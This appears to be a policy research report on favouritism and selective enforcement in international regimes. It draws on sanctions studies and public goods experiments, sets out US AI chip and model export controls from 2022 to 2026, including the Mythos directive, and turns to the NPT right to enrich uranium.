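In the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, governments comment on the record of every UN member, so a powerful state cannot keep a friend off the list. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that political ties still affect what governments criticise. Governments tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues, where criticism undermines the target government's power and legitimacy, and friends on safer topics.

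A researcher who only counted criticisms could miss this kind of bias. Under an AI agreement, for example, a government might complain about an ally's late paperwork but accuse a rival of hiding a training run. Each would count as one criticism, though the second would do far more damage. The reviews involve no penalties, so they cannot show whether governments would be equally selective in imposing them.

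In a later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that criticism from adversaries often provokes a counterproductive response, and that friends are the most effective critics but are reluctant to speak up. If so, a violator is often least likely to listen to the governments most willing to criticise it.

### Suspension from international organisations

Regional organisations can go further than criticism, for example by suspending a member whose government steals an election. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, found that they vary greatly in whether they respond, even in democratic regions. In data on flawed elections, Donno found that a response was less likely when members had competing geopolitical interests or were unsure what had happened. Election observers reduced this uncertainty because their reports made cheating harder to deny.

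However, observers do not monitor every election. If they stay away from an ally's election, the data may understate the fraud or omit it.

Case studies have found similar patterns. Van der Vleuten and Ribeiro Hoffmann (2010), in *Explaining the Enforcement of Democracy by Regional Organizations*, compared the European Union, the Southern African Development Community and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. They attribute the differences in enforcement to outside pressure and the interests of each region's leading power. Three organisations are too few for a statistical test, but case studies can examine the reasons for a decision, which regressions usually leave out.

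In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied why international organisations worldwide suspended some members for abandoning democracy or abusing human rights between 1980 and 2010, but not others. The violation did not fully explain the difference, and geopolitically powerful violators were better able to avoid suspension. Suspensions are rare, so a few cases can greatly affect such results.

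### How much ties and gravity matter

These studies agree that political ties or power usually soften punishment, but they differ on which ties matter. In Stone's African data, American aid was associated with shorter suspensions, but voting with the United States at the UN was not. For France, UN voting was associated with shorter suspensions and aid was not. Stone thinks France cared more about African governments' foreign policies because it had military and economic commitments across the continent.

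A researcher who measured American influence only by how often countries voted with Washington would have found no American favouritism in Africa. For an AI agreement, the relevant ties might be military bases, chip purchases or data centres that serve the enforcer's companies. Researchers should choose their measures before they see the results, because anyone who tries enough of them will probably find one that seems to show bias.

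The studies also differ on how much the seriousness of a violation matters. Donors gave less economic aid on average when abuses got worse, and the UN commission paid more attention to countries' actual records after the Cold War. In Africa, a borrower's economic performance helped explain when its loans stopped but not when they resumed. Conduct may matter most where a penalty is automatic, and ties where officials have a choice, though ties do not decide everything even then, since donors usually had a choice about cutting aid and still responded to abuses.

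All these comparisons could be misleading if allies differ from other states in ways nobody measured. Following one country as its political value changes, as with Iran before and after 1979, reduces this problem. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), cited by Nielsen, found that countries received roughly 60 per cent more American aid when they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Winning a seat does not make a country treat its citizens better, so better conduct is unlikely to explain the extra aid. The research concerns rewards, but a similar comparison could test whether penalties become lighter during a country's term.

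### What an AI inspectorate would have to record

Only a few states can train frontier AI models, so an AI agreement might produce too few serious violations for any of these methods to work well. Researchers could not afford to lose cases through poor records. An inspectorate would need to keep the following from the start:

- **Suspected breaches:** every credible report, with its date and source. Assessors should grade its severity before anyone decides how to respond.
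- **Inspections:** where inspectors went and why, how much notice they gave, and what access the government refused. The record should include inspections that officials proposed but never carried out.
- **Findings:** what inspectors concluded, including when they found nothing wrong, and any disagreement among them.
- **Penalties:** what the enforcers restricted, for how long, and what the country had to do to get the penalty lifted. A record of whether they imposed a penalty would have missed most of the favouritism in the IMF's African lending.
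- **Reasons for inaction:** who decided against an inspection, a finding or a penalty, and on what grounds.

These records would still omit breaches that nobody suspected, but random inspections could help estimate how many there were. Suppose allies and rivals each had 200 declared data centres, and inspectors visited 20 chosen at random from each group and found breaches at 3 in each. That would suggest about 30 data centres with breaches in each group. If ordinary inspections had found 28 among the rivals but only 10 among the allies, the inspectorate was probably overlooking many of the allies' breaches. Samples of 20 would give very rough estimates, and random visits to declared sites would not find secret ones.

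The inspectorate could also hide the country's name from the assessors who grade a breach, though they might often guess it because so few countries have frontier developers.

Governments would be most reluctant to share their reasons for inaction, which could reveal intelligence sources or embarrass an ally. The inspectorate could show these reasons in confidence to an independent reviewer and publish them later, but a long delay would make them much less useful for correcting bias. The National Security Archive did not publish documents on the Reagan administration's 1987 debate over penalising Pakistan until 2013, 15 years after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

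## Experiments and surveys on unfair enforcement

Researchers run randomized experiments with people because they cannot randomly assign countries to fair or unfair treaties. In laboratory games, they vary only how an enforcer treats the players. In survey experiments, they give people slightly different descriptions of an institution or a dispute and compare their answers.

Most of the laboratory studies use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The organisers multiply the pot and share it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Limits on AI create a similar temptation if every country gains from the others' restraint but would prefer to avoid its own.

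### Unequal inspection

*Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of selective enforcement. In the experiment, 1,038 people in the United Kingdom played an online game in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player received ten points a round and could contribute to a shared pot, which the organisers tripled. A rule required everyone to contribute at least five points. In some groups, the organisers audited players at random and fined anyone they caught below the minimum twice the shortfall.

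In most groups, the organisers randomly labelled half the players "red" and half "blue". Under fair audits, every player was equally likely to be audited. Under biased audits, red players were three times as likely to be audited as blue players, and everybody knew it. The fine was the same for both colours, so only the chance of being audited was biased.

| Groups with two colours | Chance of an audit | Decisions that met the minimum | Average contribution |
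|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 80% | 6.3 points |
| Fair audits | 20% for everyone | 88% | 6.2 points |
| Biased audits | 30% for red, 10% for blue | 84% | 6.0 points |

Fair audits raised compliance, but biased audits had no clear effect on it. Compliance was four percentage points higher under fair audits than under biased ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to about eight points. Average contributions hardly differed, because audits discouraged very generous contributions as well as very small ones.

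Fear of the fine explains little of this. Each point a player held back from the required minimum gained them half a point, because a point put in the pot returned half a point to every player. The expected fine per point was 0.6 points for red players, who faced a 30 per cent risk of audit, and 0.2 points for blue players, who faced a 10 per cent risk. Purely selfish red players would therefore have obeyed the rule, and purely selfish blue players would have broken it. Yet red players met the minimum in 86 per cent of their decisions and blue players in 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

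Columbus and colleagues suggested that the bias had made the audits seem less legitimate to all players, including those it favoured, but they did not ask players about legitimacy. They asked players what contribution was appropriate and used a second game to measure trust. Bias had no clear effect on either.

The same four researchers later reached a weaker conclusion in *Institutional rules and biased rule enforcement* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2025). With a sample of 1,254, they found no evidence that biased enforcement reduced compliance, cooperation or belief in the rule. Stating a rule affected behaviour more than enforcing it, and contributions declined over time when there was no rule.

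The best available test therefore gives little support to the idea that unequal inspection alone makes people disobey. The test may understate the problem because the bias in it was mild. Red and blue players had no history with each other, and nobody had chosen to favour blue or stood to gain by it. If an American inspectorate visited Chinese data centres three times as often as British ones, the bias would look much more deliberate.

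### Unequal power to punish

In other games the players punish each other. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) put people in groups of four and showed them what the others had contributed. Each could then pay to reduce another player's earnings. In four versions of the game, one player could make larger reductions for the same money than the other three could. In two versions, all four had equal power to punish.

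Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. A strong player can punish the others without waiting for someone else to pay for it. But a strong player also has less to fear from the others, so it may not contribute. If the strong player has no interest in enforcing cooperation, nobody else can easily enforce it instead.

Groups with a strong player cooperated as much as groups of equally strong players once the researchers controlled for players' average power to punish. Strong players punished more and earned more. This supports the realist view that an agreement can work with one dominant enforcer.

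It does not support exempting that enforcer, though. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, so the weak players were not obeying a norm that the strongest member ignored. An AI treaty that exempts great powers would be closer to a game in which the strong player could punish others but was allowed to contribute nothing.

### How enforcers get their powers and their pay

Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, ran the public goods game in rural Uganda. The 1,543 players belonged to 50 farmers' associations, whose members face a similar problem when they decide whether to sell their crops together. Each player received ten coins a round, worth about half a day's wage, and the organisers doubled whatever players put into the shared pot.

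Some groups played six rounds without punishment. In the others, one player became a monitor after two rounds and could pay one coin to take three from anyone whose contribution seemed too low. A lottery chose the monitor in some of these groups, and a secret ballot in the rest. Monitors had no share in the pot, so they gained nothing by punishing.

Players contributed 15 per cent more under a monitor chosen by lottery than in groups without a monitor, and 25 per cent more under an elected monitor. Contributions were already higher under elected monitors in the first round after the vote, before the monitors had punished anyone. Players also raised their next contribution more when an elected monitor punished them, by almost one coin on average, compared with a little over half a coin when the monitor was chosen by lottery.

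Grossman concludes that the vote itself, rather than any greater skill at the job, gave elected monitors more authority. They were more likely than lottery winners to be male, wealthy and educated, but these traits did not predict how much the group contributed. Before the vote, they had also put less into the pot than the lottery winners had. When Grossman matched monitors who faced similar contributions, the elected ones punished about as often as the lottery winners, with only weak evidence that they set a higher standard.

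*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) presents the same work with a sample of 1,541 farmers. In other laboratory games, players have not always cooperated more with an enforcer they chose. A lottery is also a fair way to choose an enforcer, so the Ugandan result shows the value of consent rather than the harm done by favouritism.

Players sometimes consent to unequal power without an election. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let people transfer their power to punish to other group members. Groups in which everyone kept this power failed to stop free riding. Where players could transfer it, those who cooperated but disliked punishing gave it to players willing to punish, and cooperation lasted. Weaker states might likewise accept a dominant inspectorate that they had empowered themselves, though they would be giving up much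 more than the players did.

An enforcer also needs help from people it is not punishing. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) describes a game in which an "authority" could punish one "citizen" after everyone had contributed, and the other citizens could then help or hinder it. When they could see clearly what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help one on a fixed salary than one who kept the fines. A country that inspectors ask for records or tip-offs about a neighbour is in a similar position, and it may be less willing to help if the enforcer's own chip or AI companies profit when a competitor is punished.

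Compliance also depends on who imposes a rule. A research summary from IZA, an economics institute, describes experiments in which people followed identical rules less often when the person imposing them came from an opposing group. They suspected that person of wanting to harm them or exert power. Once the researchers adjusted for these suspicions, the difference in compliance disappeared. If governments react similarly, China might resist a limit imposed by the United States that it would accept from a neutral body, even if the United States applied it evenly.

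Even-handed enforcement also does little to legitimize a rule that people reject. In an experiment with more than 500 people, reported in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), an authority punished either conduct that participants considered wrong or conduct they found acceptable. Those who saw it punish acceptable conduct considered it less legitimate and were less willing to obey it. A government that sees nothing wrong with training a large medical model may therefore resent a penalty even if any other country would have received the same one.

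### Opinions of international bodies and of hypocrisy

Survey experiments come closer to international politics, but they measure opinions rather than compliance. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) gave people in four countries different descriptions of international organisations that deal with the economy, security or climate change. Both the organisations' procedures and their results affected how legitimate people thought they were. More of the qualities tested mattered for economic bodies than for security or climate bodies. An AI inspectorate would probably need both fair hearings and good results to be seen as legitimate.

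Real disputes are harder to judge than the short descriptions used in survey experiments. In the Kenyan survey on the International Criminal Court, people's views of bias depended partly on their loyalty to the accused. Politicians would also campaign about an AI inspectorate, and short descriptions leave out their influence.

Chow and Levin (2024) found that when a foreign government answers American criticism by pointing to America's own misconduct, Americans become less supportive of their government's position and of punishing the other country, for example with sanctions. The reply was most effective when the American misconduct was recent and similar to what the foreign government had done. It mattered little which country made the accusation, and rebuttals from the American government did not restore the lost support.

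These results conflict with Finnemore and Farrell's argument that adversaries persuade few people when they complain, because their own records are poor. They also suggest that double standards can weaken an agreement even if restricted states go on obeying it, because voters in the enforcing state may become less willing to pay for sanctions once they learn that their own government or an ally did the same thing. But support in a survey only weakly constrains a president who can impose export controls without a vote.

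### What to ask about an AI agreement

Researchers could test whether people would accept an unequal AI treaty by describing a limit on training large models and varying who has to obey it. Some respondents would read that every country faces the same limit, and others that the United States and China are exempt. A third group could read that the limit applies to all countries but that an American ally broke it without punishment. A poll on whether people want an AI treaty would not show how they react to these differences.

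The descriptions would also have to keep the treaty's safety benefits equal across versions, because people may reject an exemption out of concern for their own safety. If people still rejected the exemption after reading that independent experts expected every version to prevent the same number of accidents, their objection would more plausibly be about fairness.

Such a survey would need large samples in several countries. Reliably detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 per cent would take about 1,500 people for each version, or 4,500 in a country where all three were tested. Americans and Europeans could not represent people in Brazil, India or Kenya, who would still be restricted under most exemptions. Asking people whether they would accept slower access to AI medicine or higher chip prices to keep the treaty would reveal more than asking whether they approve of it.

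### From players to governments

A player in these games decides alone and risks a few pounds or half a day's wage, while a government has an army, allies and a bureaucracy, and its decision may affect its survival. A government can also consult lawyers and intelligence agencies before reacting to unfair treatment, so it may respond less strongly than a player does. But it remembers how an enforcer treated it decades ago, whereas the red and blue players had just met.

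Individuals still make some of the decisions that an agreement depends on. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and senators answer to voters. Officials who deal with inspectors resemble the players who could help or hinder the authority in Dickson's experiment more than they resemble a government deciding whether to leave a treaty.

None of the main games let players leave for good, so they cannot explain why states seldom leave unequal treaties. But their results are compatible with the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members have mostly obeyed its central ban, though some have refused extra inspections. In the British game, biased audits likewise did not cause contributions to collapse. Dickson's results suggest that an enforcer may lose voluntary help more easily than basic obedience, but no single experiment has compared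 the two under the same bias.

A small drop in compliance could matter more for AI than it did in the games. When one player in six contributes too little, the pot shrinks only slightly, but a single forbidden training run could defeat the purpose of a limit on dangerous models. Suppose five developers decide independently whether to comply. If each has an 88 per cent chance of complying, as under fair audits, the chance that all five comply is 53 per cent. At 84 per cent, as under biased audits, it falls to 42 per cent. Real developers would face different incentives and would watch one another, so these figures only illustrate how a difference too small for the British experiment to confirm could still be important.

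## Who has been restricted and who exempted under AI controls since 2022

The closest evidence of how a leading state limits other countries' AI is the controls the United States has imposed since 2022, first on chips and then on models. These are national measures rather than enforcement of an agreed rule, and no treaty obliges other countries to accept them. They therefore show whom the United States restricts when it is free to choose, but not how it would treat countries with which it had signed an AI treaty.

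### Chip controls and national quotas

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made versions with slower connections for China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection threshold and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, largely to prevent resale to China.

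The controls also depended on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines for chip factories. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, describes both countries as unwilling participants.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the whole world into three groups. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised its terms:

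| Group | Buying advanced chips | Building data centres abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies and partners | No licence | One authorisation for sites almost anywhere |
| Most other countries | Licences up to a national quota, then refusal | Authorisation for specified sites only |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China | Presumed refusal at any quantity | None |

The 18 exempt from quotas included Japan, Taiwan, Britain and most of western Europe, but not Israel, India, Singapore or Poland, a NATO ally. The standard quota covered about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through the end of 2027, and a government could double it by signing a security arrangement with Washington.

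The diffusion rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, though companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could still send weights to most of the world. The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The restriction would therefore have loosened as developers released stronger open models.

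Chip companies and several partner governments protested the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

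The diffusion rule openly treated countries unequally, but a government could read it and learn how it was ranked. No published ranking of countries on the same scale has replaced it.

### Easier sales to China

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to meet the earlier thresholds. It allowed sales again in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

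President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the main conditions are these:

- **Performance:** the chip must score below 21,000 on the American measure of total processing performance (TPP), and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 scores about 15,800.
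- **Supply:** the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- **Volume:** shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. An exporter that had supplied a million chips at home could send 500,000.
- **Users:** the chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
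- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory must check the chips before each shipment.

The White House also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips of this class but exempted most domestic uses. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff gives the government a share of those sales.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes a senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS did not apply this reasoning to the other arms-embargoed countries, which still faced refusal, or to Chinese companies abroad. As a result, companies in China, the main US rival, got better terms than their own subsidiaries in a friendly state. A firm in Shanghai might obtain an H200, for example,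 while a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent almost certainly would not. BIS presumably expected to lose track of chips more easily in third countries.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next large change, announced in mid-November 2026, took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

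Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the data centre using them will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

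The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick determined that these five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report those sales. A Malaysian company's data centre may therefore need a licence for the same chips that a qualifying American company in Malaysia can receive without one.

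A fair rule could take the risk of diversion into account. This rule appeared days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials can also audit and prosecute an American company more easily than a foreign one. But a company's nationality is a crude substitute for its record, and a careful Malaysian operator can improve its checks more easily than it can move its headquarters.

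The procedure was also one-sided because BIS used an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented on it. Governments and companies have until 19 January 2027 to object.

The Southeast Asian governments nevertheless responded mildly. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore would not condone companies using its name to evade other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Malaysia had already begun checking whether imported chips had left the country again. Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry that the FBI requested, and found server racks without chips.

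China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen did not settle the dispute. The two governments' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

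### The June 2026 directive

Until 2026, American controls limited the hardware behind AI far more than the use of finished models. That changed with two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems. The first participants were all American, which frustrated foreign diplomats. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, for general use.

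On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government imposed the ban because it considered the technology essential to national security and believed that adversaries could exploit a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Amazon had reportedly raised the security concern, and Anthropic disagreed with it.

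Anthropic could not readily separate American users from foreign ones, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens, to whom the directive did not apply. The EU lost the access it had just been offered.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected large companies and agencies, all American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the directive, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

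The security concern may have been sincere, since a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous if misused. The White House and Anthropic were working during those weeks on a way to judge how serious flaws in the safeguards are, which would be a good reason to lift the directive. But such a flaw would be dangerous whichever country the user came from. Nationality was at best a rough guide to who might misuse the models, and the directive treated a hospital's security team in Denmark the same as a hacker working for North Korea.

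Another possible explanation for the ban on foreign users is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had little to do with foreigners. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. RUSI considers Anthropic a public example of what Washington can do to an AI developer. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request, so the pressure was not confined to Anthropic. However, the government did not publish a ban on foreign users of OpenAI's models.

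### Trusted partners and Pax Silica

Allied governments objected publicly. Two days after the directive, Canada's Mark Carney said "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe.

At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warns that Washington could grant or remove this privilege at will, leaving allies to compete for it. The diffusion rule had also favoured a list of friendly countries, but the names and the benefits of being listed were public. RUSI asks who would set the new tiers, by what published criteria, and how a country placed in a lower tier could appeal.

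Some governments would accept such a scheme if they helped to run it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, wanted partners included so that they applied "similar standards" instead of "having something that gets imposed". He objected to the procedure rather than to restriction itself, though the UAE would expect to be one of the partners.

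Allies kept cooperating with Washington on other matters while it restricted their access to the most advanced models. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 24 governments behind the Pax Silica declaration. The Europeans may have valued the minerals and supply chains enough to overlook the insult, or hoped that membership would help them regain access.

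### Exemptions for governments' own AI

American chip controls have never capped the size of a model that an American company may train. They restrict what others can buy, which is why critics compare them to kicking away a ladder. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked American developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models 30 days before release. The order also gave the government access before any ally and set the threshold for covered models in a classified document. Meanwhile, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

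The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that a ministry or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If someone later uses the same system for another purpose, such as ordinary police work, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. It also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

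Every party can use these exemptions on the same terms, unlike exemptions reserved for a list of 18 allies. EU lawmakers also had limited freedom, because the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states. Neither law caps what models can do, so no government can yet use the exemptions to escape such a cap.

The EU has been more open than the US about its powers over civilian models. In the AI Act, it published the grounds on which its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the developer's model. RUSI treats this as the main contrast with the American order, which uses a threshold that companies and governments outside the scheme cannot see.

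### Chinese controls as leverage

China also restricts exports and relaxes the restrictions when that suits its diplomacy. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States. Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, one week after threatening countermeasures over the new American rule, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

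A Chinese trade researcher quoted in that report described the extension as goodwill, but it lasts only two months, so Beijing will soon be able to bargain over it again. A separate ban on supplying American military users stayed in force throughout.

China took other measures in more direct response to American ones. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (于, 2026) describes these measures as a response to restrictions on Chinese companies. China calls the American chip controls "discriminatory", but its own controls also single out a country, and they remain in place for as long as the dispute continues.

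### Friendship, bargaining power and discretion

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023, and most of the diffusion rule, followed friendship with Washington fairly closely, with allies keeping their access while China lost it. That pattern did not hold in 2026, when the administration eased some sales to China in January and cut off allies and rivals together in June. Rivals were still no better off than allies overall. Britain and Germany could buy stronger chips than the H200 throughout, without the conditions that China had to meet.

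Bargaining power explains more of the record. China has rare earths and a large market, and it obtained an exception that Cuba and Sudan did not. The H20 is the clearest case, because the treatment of the same chip and the same country changed between April and July 2025. Trade negotiations had progressed in those months, while China's military had become no less of a concern, and Lutnick himself linked the change to the negotiations. Stone found a similar pattern at the IMF, where borrowers that mattered to the leading members waited less time for their loans to resume.

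The most consistent feature of the record is official discretion. A few officials could quickly impose and remove controls, as they did with the diffusion rule, the H20 and Mythos. Some flexibility is defensible because a fixed threshold for chips or models soon becomes outdated. Quick reversals can also correct mistakes, and allied complaints may have helped end the June directive. But a government deciding whether to rely on American AI, or to join an agreement that the United States enforces, has to plan years ahead, and even allies were not guaranteed access for the whole month of June.

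The H200 was an older chip when China gained access to it, while Mythos 5 was new and had alarming abilities, so an official could sensibly have allowed one and blocked the other. Nobody can tell how much bargaining power, security advice or the administration's quarrel with one company influenced these decisions, because there have been so few of them and most of the internal arguments are still secret.

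### Whether others built or bought alternatives

Kerry reports that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 national AI projects in 2026. Latin America has Latam-GPT, Southeast Asia has SEA-LION, and several Arab states have models trained on Arabic. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

Most of this began before the June directive, so the directive cannot have caused it. Even the EU's plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology came out a few days earlier. European officials cited the cut-off to justify the plan, but politicians tend to cite any event that supports a policy they already want. Better evidence of the directive's effect would be a budget that grew after 12 June, or a government contract that moved away from an American supplier because of the ban.

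There is more evidence of countries buying AI models than building them, at least among those that cannot afford to develop a frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The US government cannot switch off a model whose weights a customer has already downloaded. But open models are also cheap and easy to adapt, which would attract buyers even if American policy were steady.

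Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary at the time of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, compares the two episodes. After the leaks, Europeans looked for local data centres and providers, and the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Europeans remained distrustful, but thirteen years later their leaders were still complaining of dependence on American technology. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

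China has gone furthest in replacing American supplies. DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and Bessent blamed weak Chinese demand for H200s on China's own chips. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave its companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when they were worse.

The Cairo Review essay predicted in 2025 that American policy would also prevent any international agreement on AI safety, because China would not take part. The United States and China opened an AI dialogue in September 2026 with the chip controls still in place. Cooperation among the allies who help enforce those controls is under more strain. American legislators have proposed extending export restrictions to Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines by law, and CEPA reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments resent Washington setting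 terms they could have negotiated.

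## The claimed right to peaceful technology and the charge that AI limits protect the leaders

Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT expected to keep civilian nuclear technology. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Governments now make a similar claim about AI, and some suspect that the leading states would use safety limits to stop others from catching up.

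### Whether the right covers enrichment

A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so governments have argued since the 1960s about whether Article IV covers enrichment. The treaty does not mention enrichment. Several countries proposed amendments that would have guaranteed access to the whole fuel cycle, including reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them.

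Iran reads the article broadly. Its ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), told the NPT review conference in April that members have "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". In December Iran's diplomats denied that the treaty or any other binding instrument limits enrichment to 3 per cent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The text gives this reading some support, since it protects "production" and rules out discrimination. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons of their own.

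The American case rests mainly on Iran's conduct. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, explains that Article IV protects only activities that conform with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, so it does not cover a secret programme or one aimed at a bomb. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026), the American representative accuses Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III", the safeguards article, and of enriching to a level with no credible civilian use. The published statement does not discuss how far Article IV extends. However, Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who opposes the spread of fuel-making, writes in *Getting Iran’s right to enrich wrong* that the representative also called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary".

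American governments have not always denied the right. According to Goodman, the United States told other countries during the treaty negotiations that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Sokolski's organisation, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, acknowledges that senior officials under George W. Bush and Obama publicly conceded that Iran had such a right, though it thinks they were wrong. In May 2026 President Trump said Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

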